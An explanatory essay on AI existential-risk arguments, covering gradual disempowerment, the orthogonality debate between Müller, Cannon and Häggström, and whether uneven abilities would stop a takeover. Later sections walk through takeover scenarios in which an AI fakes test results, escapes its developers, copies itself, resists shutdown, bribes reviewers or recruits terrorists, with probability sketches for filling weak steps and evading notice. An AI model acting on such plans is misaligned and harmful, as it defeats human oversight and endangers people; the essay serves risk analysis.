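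In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual picture, in which an abrupt large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, with one in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls these the *decisive* and *accumulative* hypotheses. In her accumulative scenario for 2040, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared.

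A small failure can have a large effect on an electricity network that has lost most of its spare capacity. Suppose three power lines share a load of 90 units, and each can carry 50. If one fails, the other two carry 45 each and customers notice nothing. If a second fails, the last line has to carry 90 and fails too. Kasirzadeh thinks societies can lose their resilience in a similar way, with partial recoveries along the way.

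Her hypothesis ends in collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues are equally worried about a world that keeps running smoothly without people. Rising crime, bank failures and blackouts would be warning signs of an accumulative catastrophe, but a country could be heading for gradual disempowerment even with low crime, a growing economy and excellent public services.

### Three ways to lose power

"Disempowerment" can therefore describe quite different lives. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three forms:

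- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning roughly that they can wrongly make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power over someone is not always illegitimate. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good everyday lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
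- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales's terms are also useful for gradual routes, though he sets these aside to focus on AI that seizes power. The citizens who live on government payments are disenfranchised if people no longer have any real say in how the country develops, but they are not incapacitated, since they have more money than before. They may also be dominated if AI systems control the payments and could stop them without regard for anyone's interests, even if the payments always arrive. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, while absolute disempowerment includes incapacitation.

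Bales notes that many systems with limited goals might together disempower people without any of them aiming to. But such systems could still have broad abilities, like Omohundro's chess robot.

### How general AI would have to be

Most of these scenarios involve no AI acting against anyone, so the total amount of human work AI can do matters more than what any one system can do. When earlier machines took over jobs such as weaving and arithmetic, people moved to work that machines couldn't do, and they kept their leverage because employers and governments still needed them. For the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe to be completed, AI would have to do most of the work that gives people leverage, including new kinds of work as they appear. That includes physical work, because a government that needs human soldiers and electricians has to keep them on its side.

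This is a lot of generality, but it can be spread across many systems. One could do the accounts, another could drive the lorries and a third could keep people company, as in Drexler's model of AI services. They wouldn't have to be better than the best humans, only good and cheap enough for employers to prefer them. A single general system would probably speed up the handover, because nobody would have to develop a new product for each job. People would then have less time to retrain.

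Gaps in what AI can do would therefore protect people. If machines could do everything except repair power lines, the repair crews could stop the economy by going on strike. They might use that power to bargain for everyone, or just accept very high wages.

Other scenarios don't require AI to do as wide a range of work. Kasirzadeh writes that her main argument holds for both AGI and narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in particular domains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies routes to disaster. For gradual loss of control, it lists the AI's competence as "variable" and attributes the risk to many systems together rather than to a single agent or event. So society could collapse in the way Kasirzadeh describes well before AI could do most jobs. But the survivors' work would then be valuable again, so AI would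 be less likely to keep them out of power permanently, even if they never fully recovered.

### Whether people could keep or regain control

People who no longer earn wages could live on investments, and they could spend some of their returns without falling far behind. Suppose AI systems that own assets reinvest all their returns, while people spend 5% of theirs and reinvest the rest. By the time the AI systems' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, people's wealth will have grown about 6,300-fold, so it will have fallen by only 37% relative to the AI systems'.

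This calculation assumes that governments keep protecting people's property, and it doesn't apply to people who have no investments to start with. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most aristocrats did not end up destitute, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

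Voters have power that doesn't depend on their work. Pensioners are influential in many democracies. Voters could tax AI profits, ban AI systems from owning property, or require a person to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures like these but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. These are good reasons to expect voters' influence to weaken, but they don't show that voters would lose all of it, especially if they acted while the economy still needed them.

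Another objection is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument and adds that it could even increase people's effective control. It also questions whether people would fail to deal with the problems as they emerged. If every government had an honest adviser that told it the economy was on course to kill everyone, it is hard to see why they would all carry on. Large countries regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war.

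Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they also think the overall result could get worse even if every system followed its instructions. An honest adviser might correctly tell a company that automation will ruin the country if everyone does it, and that holding back alone will ruin the company. Good advice would then help only if the people who received it could make and enforce agreements, which is more realistic for a few powerful governments than for thousands of companies.

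People who hand power to an aligned AI are still in control if the AI would return it when asked. Otherwise they have lost control, however well the AI treats them, although the result might not be a catastrophe.

Opinions about the size of the risk vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, in addition to other risks from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that catastrophes of this gradual kind are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Both figures are personal judgements.

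In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons why a gradual loss of control might not be reversible. If people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying to find one. The first problem would exist even if the AI were perfectly obedient. People who hadn't run a hospital or a power grid for thirty years would need a long time to relearn how, and they couldn't switch off the AI in the meantime. Under the Safety Report's 2026 wording, this could count as loss of control because recovery would be extremely costly. Recovery would probably be impossible only if something actively prevented it, such as AI that resisted or rival countries that took advantage.

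*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors who expect someone to buy the products. If most people had no money, or if institutions were failing one after another, companies might no longer be able to build better AI, and people could regain some leverage. Critch's production web avoids this problem because its companies supply each other with everything they need, which would require machines to do a very wide range of physical work.

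## The objection that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence (2021)

Gradual loss of control doesn't require any AI to have a harmful goal. Bostrom's argument does, and he used the orthogonality thesis to show that a superintelligence could have one. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected that the thesis holds only for a limited kind of intelligence, which would not be enough to put an AI beyond human control. They reduced the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

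1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

An argument like this fails if a word changes its meaning partway through, and Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" does. In the first premise it means *general intelligence*, the human kind but more of it, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with people in virtually all domains. In the second premise it means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding ways to reach a goal that the system already has.

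Müller and Cannon accept each premise, but under a different meaning of "intelligence". They therefore agree that a superintelligence would be out of human control. They dispute whether its goal could be anything at all, and so whether the argument shows that losing control of it would threaten humanity.

### A general intelligence could reconsider its goals

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reject this reading because general intelligence seems to include the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worth doing, and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

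A defender could resist this by saying that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but don't, that they reflect on their goals but never revise them, or that they revise them but don't act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect about. But then extinction would be bad only by some people's standards, and those who warn about it don't usually say that. The other is that an AI could see what was right but have no motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own defence.

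### A Go program can't leave the board

The other way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo already has superhuman skill at reaching one goal, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything except the game. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it can think about electricity, computers and people. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside a *frame*, the range of things a system treats as relevant to its problem.

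Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to rethink the problem as the general does, and Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would never question its own goal.

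To illustrate, they imagine a superintelligent Go player called AlphaGo+++ and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The standard argument allows four of these and supposedly rules out the other ten. The table paraphrases some of the fourteen.

| Allowed | Supposedly ruled out |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
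| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate people's rights. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than winning at Go. |

They see no principled reason for a system to have the thoughts on the left but not those on the right. They allow that there may be a continuum between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection, and that some technical design might fall in the middle. They do not explore this possibility, although the standard argument depends on such a system.

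### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought that instrumental intelligence was enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he wrote that he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligence could by definition do any kind of thinking that people can, including moral thinking, but it would use all of it to pursue the goals it already had.

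He distinguished two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a system. A thought is weakly accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is. All fourteen thoughts would be weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But more intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible, since a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the Go player will correctly reject the claim that, other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

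This answers the complaint that the line between the two columns is arbitrary. The right-hand column mixes facts with values. A good planner would benefit from knowing that world domination causes suffering, if only because people who suffer may fight back. The standard argument allows for a system that knows this, and requires only that the system doesn't treat the suffering as a reason to stop.

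Häggström used Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity to explain why reflection might not change a system's goal. An agent can only compare two goals by the standard of the goal it already has. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make ten a day and will run for 100 days. On the first evening, it considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Keeping its goal would result in 1,000 paperclips, while switching would leave only ten. By its present standard, it should keep its goal, however good the case for ecosystems is.

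An AI built to make paperclips would switch to another goal if that led to more paperclips. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI can read the paperclip maker's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström expected goal changes to be rare outside special situations like this one.

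People seem to change their goals more easily. Häggström attributed this to confusion about our final goals, which leads us to try out different ones. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers complicate this suggestion because they overrule their drive for food, even if they can't get rid of it.

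#### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the step about judging a new goal by the old one. In a critic's simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall won't be blue, but by then she won't want it to be. According to the paper, she never fails to take the necessary means to a goal she has, so she is never instrumentally irrational.

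The critic answered that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and her choice will prevent it. That seems right if she wants the wall to end up blue, but it would be wrong if she wanted only to satisfy whatever goal she had at the time. An agent like that might even prefer to give itself very easy goals. Häggström's mechanism therefore applies to agents that judge the whole future by their present goal, and whether AI systems will be like that depends on how people build them.

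### What "general" has to include

In an online discussion of the paper, Müller said that he and Cannon had looked for a sound version of the standard argument and failed to find one, but weren't claiming that AI poses no existential risk. He restated their question as whether one system could be both out of human control and able to have any goal. He also accepted that the first premise might be stronger than necessary, since a risk exists if a superintelligence *could* be out of control, even if it isn't certain to be.

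Several commenters objected that an agent can consider a moral claim without being motivated by it. Müller maintained that, on his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. This interpretation is poor because the thesis concerns which final goals an agent can have, and an agent can think about things it doesn't want.

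The distinction between the two kinds of intelligence also doesn't match the one between narrow and broad systems. Müller and Cannon give Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of instrumental intelligence, but that definition already includes breadth and learning. It leaves out the choice of goals. Müller and Cannon use "general" to mean that a system can also judge its own goals. Most definitions of AGI don't require a system to use that ability, or to have good goals if it does. As *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out, these definitions describe what a system can do, not what it is trying to do.

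AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, shows that an agent could plan broadly without being able to reason about its goals. It would learn to maximise reward extremely well in an unknown environment, but it has no way to revise what counts as reward. One commenter offered a version of it as a counterexample to the paper. Another replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, as Müller and Cannon had already noted. But that inability is what makes it a counterexample, since AIXI could still plan outside a game. It would need far too much computation to be built, so it shows only that such a mind is conceivable.

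That answers the charge that the argument is invalid. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean broad skill at reaching goals, and both premises can still be true. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger as a claim about probability. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that a terrible goal would survive the process that made a system so capable.

### If there are moral facts

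Häggström admitted that his reply might fail if morality is objective. For that to happen, three disputed claims would all have to be true:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in the form he needed: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- *Moral internalism*, again in a strong form: an agent that knows them will act on them.

He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker should abandon paperclips for something more worthwhile. He conceded that his defence was partly circular, because it assumed that an agent could have a stable final goal of any kind, which the Tall Order would rule out.

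Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't assign it a probability of zero. The possibility that it is true therefore lowers the overall risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. If there is a 20% chance that it is true, the overall risk is 8%.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

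Internalism might not help much even if it is true. Dung argues that it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can say that the AI didn't really judge killing to be wrong, perhaps because it used the word "wrong" without fully grasping it, but the AI would still have killed everyone. On the rival view, externalism, the AI could mean what it said and still not care. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes how someone could sincerely endorse a moral judgement in this way without feeling any motivation.

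An AI that did act on objective morality might also be dangerous. Bostrom wrote that if pleasure is all that matters, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to rearrange all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure. He suggested a compromise: it would convert nearly the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

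A moral AI might not be under human control either. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

Reflection might also lead different agents to different goals. One commenter on Müller and Cannon's paper imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent but need never switch allegiance, because their preferences came from history, not logic. Häggström describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads to one of a limited number of stable goals. Developers would then have to make sure that a system started close enough to a good goal.

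### Arguments that don't mention general intelligence

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), scenarios in which AI adopts goals that conflict with ours typically assume AGI or superintelligence, so the objection would apply widely if it worked. But Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan, understand power and excel at tasks that confer it, and Cappelen and colleagues refer to "extremely powerful" AI. Neither argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so neither can be invalid for that reason.

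Müller and Cannon could still ask why a system that understands power would never question what it uses power for. This objection affects the estimates in Carlsmith's argument but not its logic. His fourth premise, which he puts at 65%, is that some misaligned systems will seek power in very damaging ways. If reflection led enough of these systems to give up harmful goals that this estimate fell to 40%, his original total would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. Justifying that reduction would require evidence about how AI systems reflect.

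The fourth premise also requires only that some systems behave badly. If each of ten systems had an independent 90% chance of reasoning its way to a harmless goal, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35%. Systems trained in similar ways, however, would probably succeed or fail together.

The less general an AI can be and still escape human control, the weaker the objection is. Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be good at ethics because it is good at everything. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were superior only in some strategically important domains. Such an AI need not be good at moral reasoning, let alone likely to act on it.

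### Systems trained on human text

Müller and Häggström both discuss a system that starts with a definite goal, whereas a language model's goals, if it has any, emerge from training. Müller made a related point in the online discussion. He said that people who discuss instrumental intelligence tend to imagine themselves inside the machine, and that the machines companies are building may not think that way.

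A language model can discuss all fourteen of the Go player's thoughts, so it is clearly not limited to a board game, and it can explain the moral objections to robbing a bank. Thorstad contrasts language models with a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it replied that the game gives points for opening chests, not for hoarding keys. This reply, like its answer about curing cancer, is only weak evidence of what an agent built on the model would do.

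Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, based partly on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits besides moral ones. If Railton is right, a system that became broadly intelligent would normally acquire moral abilities as well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. It points out that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms make good decisions. But an evolved link between intelligence and values in animals doesn't show that machines must have one, because developers train machines in other ways.

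Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward very well. Some programs that play video games have learned to circle, collecting points, instead of playing as their developers intended. Skill and goal are independent in these cases. He leaves open whether the same is true of a system that can handle a wide range of difficult tasks in the real world. Perhaps only certain kinds of reward can produce such a system, which would limit the goals it could have.

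Today's broad systems get much of their ability from human writing, and it would be hard to remove everything about right and wrong from that writing without removing much else. This supports Müller and Cannon's expectation that a broad system will understand moral reasons. It is weaker evidence that the system will act on them, since the same texts also explain how to lie and why people do it. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) argues that even a model trained only to predict text could develop dangerous goals.

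Reflection could also make a well-behaved system worse. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a new environment might lead an AI to reflect on its values and change them. An AI that could consider how it got its goals might reject them if people had used overly coercive means to control it. So if broad systems can revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon expect, developers can't assume that a system given a good goal will keep it.

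## Whether uneven abilities would stop a takeover (from 2022)

A system with a harmful goal would still need the ability to achieve it. Today's AI models have uneven abilities, so one that tried to take over might fail at one step even if it did everything else very well.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI could cause disasters long before anyone builds AGI, for example by helping people make a biological weapon or a dirty bomb. But it says loss of control does "rely on the existence of AGI". The article gives no reason for this exception, though the comparison with misuse suggests one.

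### When people supply the missing skills

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes a 2022 study in which Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known weapon. The system could not act on this list. Someone who wanted to use it would have had to choose a compound, obtain the ingredients, make it without being poisoned, hide it from the police and release it. These steps take a wide range of abilities, but people already have that range, so a chemist who wanted to kill people would need the AI only to generate the list.

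Transformer compares this kind of risk to a toddler with a gun. The weapon needs no goals or understanding of the world. Misuse could kill many people, but it isn't loss of control in the Safety Report's sense while somebody is directing the tool. It could become loss of control if, for example, a criminal released an AI agent with instructions to spread and then couldn't call it back. The agent would then have to operate without its owner's help.

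An AI acting alone would thus have to supply everything the chemist supplies, or get someone else to. This makes Transformer's exception plausible for a system with only one skill. The exception is less convincing for the systems that the same article expects to cause the first society-wide risks. Those systems would be superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, so they could still negotiate well enough to hire someone. They would fall short of AGI on most definitions, but they wouldn't be narrow.

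### What an AI acting alone would have to do

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for concrete accounts of how control might be lost. They found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were specific enough for their cost to be estimated. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. These counts reflect what writers have imagined in detail, which may be a poor guide to what is likely. Stix and colleagues also warn that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, so their method may overrepresent it.

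The scenarios are more useful as a guide to the skills involved. In Kalra and Boudreaux's infrastructure scenario, organisations throughout the United States adopt an AI that protects their computer networks. The AI comes to treat human delays as a security risk, so it locks out administrators and resists attempts to shut it down. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI survives in backups and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at about $13 trillion, based on what hurricanes like Sandy and Maria would have cost if they had hit the whole country.

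This AI needs few skills besides network security, because its customers have installed it everywhere and authorized it to act. An AI that nobody had installed would first have to break into thousands of different networks.

In a pandemic scenario by Barnett and Gillen, the AI starts with less help. It takes over the data centre where its developers are training it, fakes its test results, escapes through security flaws and copies itself around the world. It then manipulates terrorist groups into making biological weapons with its help and releasing them. It therefore needs to be good at deception, hacking, persuasion and biology, but people do the physical work.

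The table lists what an AI would need to carry out four kinds of attack entirely alone, and who might do part of the work for it. The lists are inferred from these scenarios and are probably incomplete.

| Outcome | Skills for an AI acting alone | Who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure attack | Breaking into many kinds of control system, understanding the equipment well enough to disable it, getting back in after engineers respond | Operators who have already given it access |
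| Engineered pandemic | Escaping its developers, biological design, laboratory work, secret purchasing and distribution | Terrorist groups |
| Market disruption | Obtaining accounts and capital, predicting other traders, concealing its trades, getting round trading pauses | A fund that runs it for profit |
| Human extinction | Everything needed for a pandemic, plus finding the survivors and overcoming them | Robots that people have already built |

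The third row lists the skills an AI would need to cause deliberate and lasting disruption. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash had few of these skills and still caused chaos, but it lasted only minutes. In the extinction scenario that Stix and colleagues take from Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and then uses drones to kill survivors in bunkers and on submarines. To keep operating afterwards, the AI would also have to run power stations and make computer chips without human workers.

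Nobody knows how good an AI would have to be at each of these things. Stix and colleagues found that researchers disagree even about whether it would need to be able to copy itself. AI companies usually set thresholds for one ability at a time, so they could miss a system whose abilities are dangerous in combination.

### A plan with one weak step

An invented example shows how much one weak ability can matter. Suppose a takeover plan has five necessary steps, and success at one doesn't affect the chances at the others. The probability that the plan works is then the product of the five steps' probabilities.

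| System | Chance at each of steps 1–4 | Chance at step 5 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.95 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Even | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Uneven, with outside help at step 5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 65% |

The uneven system has a higher average than the even one, 0.78 against 0.7, but is only half as likely to succeed. Tests that average a model's scores across many tasks could therefore overestimate its chances of carrying out a long plan. But outside help with a single step makes the uneven system almost four times as likely to succeed as the even one, so its weakness protects people only as long as nothing makes up for it.

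The system might also choose a different plan, so a weakness would stop a takeover only if it affected every plan that might work. If the system could avoid the fifth step with a longer, eight-step plan, and had a 95% chance of success at each step, it would succeed 66% of the time. A model that can't judge whether a stack of boxes will fall over would presumably choose a plan that doesn't involve stacking boxes.

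### Ways to fill the gap

An AI with money could hire people. In the cybersecurity scenario, which Stix and colleagues take from Shah and colleagues, an AI steals billions of dollars and uses the money to bribe the people who review its code. People might also do harmless-looking jobs for an AI without knowing what the jobs were for. But anyone who knows part of the plan might report it. If each accomplice has a 5% chance of going to the police, the plan has a 60% chance of staying secret with ten accomplices and a 21% chance with thirty. The AI also has to be able to judge the work of the people it hires. If it knows nothing about laboratories, it may not realise that the biologist it is paying has made a mistake or is lying.

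An AI that is bad at chemistry could use a specialised chemistry model, just as people do, and that model would be less likely than a human helper to call the police. The AI would still need to find a model with the missing skill, and models trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses.

Copies of the same system help with some weaknesses and not others. A second copy can check the first one's work for careless mistakes, but if the system doesn't understand how a court reaches a decision, a thousand copies probably won't either. Karnofsky's argument from numbers avoids this problem because he assumed each copy could already do almost any job a person can do from a computer.

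Repeated attempts can substitute well for skill when failure has no consequences. With a 0.1 chance each time, fifteen independent tries at the fifth step would raise the chance of at least one success to 79%, and the whole plan's chance to 65%, as high as with outside help. An AI guessing passwords on a neglected server might be able to retry this freely. But if each failed try has a one in five chance of alerting someone who ends the plan, the chance of getting past the fifth step is only 36%, however often the AI tries, and the whole plan's chance is 29%. Repetition also doesn't help if the system fails for the same reason each time.

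All of these remedies require the AI to know what it is bad at. A system that wrongly believes it has a 0.9 chance of completing the fifth step won't look for help. It would also be hard to hire someone to provide the judgement needed to coordinate the whole plan, such as deciding what to do when a government responds unexpectedly. A human strategist would need to know the plan, and most people would refuse to help. One who agreed might end up in charge, which would make the case closer to misuse than to loss of control.

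It therefore matters which ability is weak. An AI could do without physical dexterity if it had people willing to work for it. Poor judgement about its own limits, or about how people will react, would be much harder to compensate for.

### Grace's case that intelligence is not enough

Even a system with no weak abilities might be unable to overpower people. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questioned the assumption that an AI somewhat more capable than the best humans would take control from them. She argued mainly that people get most of their power from the society they live in.

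She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob inherits knowledge and tools from earlier generations, and he can cooperate with millions of people through banks and the internet. On this view, an AI as intelligent as a human would have very little power by itself. Its power would depend on whether people let it own things, sign contracts and hold important jobs. If its owners kept the money it earned, it might do valuable work for years without becoming more powerful.

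Grace also thought people confuse what a human can do with what a human society can do. It took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Grace therefore thought people shouldn't expect an AI slightly more capable than von Neumann to invent better weapons by itself.

She allowed for an exception that matters for uneven systems. If a mathematical problem is slightly too hard for the best mathematician, it may be too hard for all of humanity, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass everyone combined. The same may be true of finding a flaw in widely used software. An AI with one such talent could sometimes do what no society can, although it would still need other abilities to use the result.

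Grace's own best guess weakens the argument from society. She expected AI systems to be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating with each other, two of Bob's main advantages over Alice. The remaining obstacle is access, which Stix and colleagues expect businesses and governments to have growing reasons to provide. People could refuse, as Grace suggested, but they would give up something valuable each time.

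#### People with tools

Grace argued that the right comparison is between AI agents and people who have AI tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. Similarly, an AI that was superhuman at hacking might face security teams with equally good software. People might also prefer to give important jobs to a person with tools, because they can't be sure what an AI agent's goals are.

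This would make a takeover harder, but perhaps not in the situations that matter most. Grace expected agents to keep a substantial advantage where events move quickly and the strategic situation keeps changing, as they probably would during a takeover. Defenders also have to use their tools, and a hospital may not have bought the security program that could find every flaw in its network.

#### How much room there is to be better

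Some tasks leave little room for superhuman performance. No machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and Grace doubted that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Politics might be similar, in which case even an extremely intelligent planner's predictions would soon prove wrong. She also imagined that people would become harder to persuade as AI-written advertising improved.

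This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI foresees everything its opponents will do. But an AI competing with people only has to be better than they are. Grace accepted that competitive tasks probably leave a lot of room to outperform people. Hacking and military strategy are both competitive, and an uneven system might be far ahead of people in one and level with them in the other.

#### Clever people don't rule the world

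Greater intelligence doesn't seem to bring people much power. Grace cited estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She added that the high-IQ society Mensa isn't a major force, and that elephants don't rule gnats. Power also depends on money, allies and a reputation for honesty, and an AI may have none of them.

The evidence about IQ is relevant to a single AI with about the same speed and opportunities as a person. It is less relevant to one that thinks much faster than people or can run a million copies of itself, because people with high IQs can't do either. Grace accepted that the outcome depends on quantity. All the AI systems in the world probably couldn't take over if they amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably could if they amounted to a million human civilisations. She also pointed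 out that the relevant quantity is the amount of thinking that goes into seizing power, which might be a tiny part of the total.

#### The comparison with corporations

Grace's last argument was that the usual case for AI risk would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals, they can do things that no individual can, and their goals differ from humanity's. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the human race.

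One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Grace answered, rightly, that the case for AI risk then needs to mention this difference. A large company employs specialists with nearly every skill a takeover would need, but it can't count on them to help. An AI with uneven abilities would have the same problem if it hired people for the steps it did badly, and would escape it only as machines took over those steps. So an AI may need broad abilities more to stop depending on people who might object to its plan than to make the plan.

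Grace ended by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Chances to step in

Another objection is that people would have several opportunities to prevent a disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls these checkpoints and reconstructs the argument from articles and interviews. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to do all of the following:

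- build it;
- give up control of the resources it needs, such as electricity and computer chips;
- automate the whole economy;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to switch it off when it became threatening.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the first was enough, and his advice to anyone worried about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In a 2023 magazine article, Blake Richards and colleagues emphasised the second and third. They argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would need them to supply its power and hardware, much as people need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to kill them and would turn off the computers.

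*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* answers that people who rely on the later checkpoints underestimate what a superintelligence could do. It could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons facilities, store copies of itself in many places and make power grids depend on it, so that switching it off would do enormous damage. The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they built it and agree not to build it. Models have already acquired abilities that their developers didn't predict. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, though a serious accident might make companies more willing to stop.

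Most of this answer applies only to a superintelligence. An uneven system that could break into computers but couldn't earn money or win allies would have trouble replacing servers that people took away from it. The later checkpoints are therefore more useful against uneven systems than against a superintelligence.

Unevenness makes an AI easier to stop after it has started to cause trouble, but it may make people less likely to stop it earlier, at the first checkpoint. People would find it hard to agree on a ban for a model that still made silly mistakes, and those mistakes might convince them that it wasn't dangerous. They would also be more willing to give it access to important systems.

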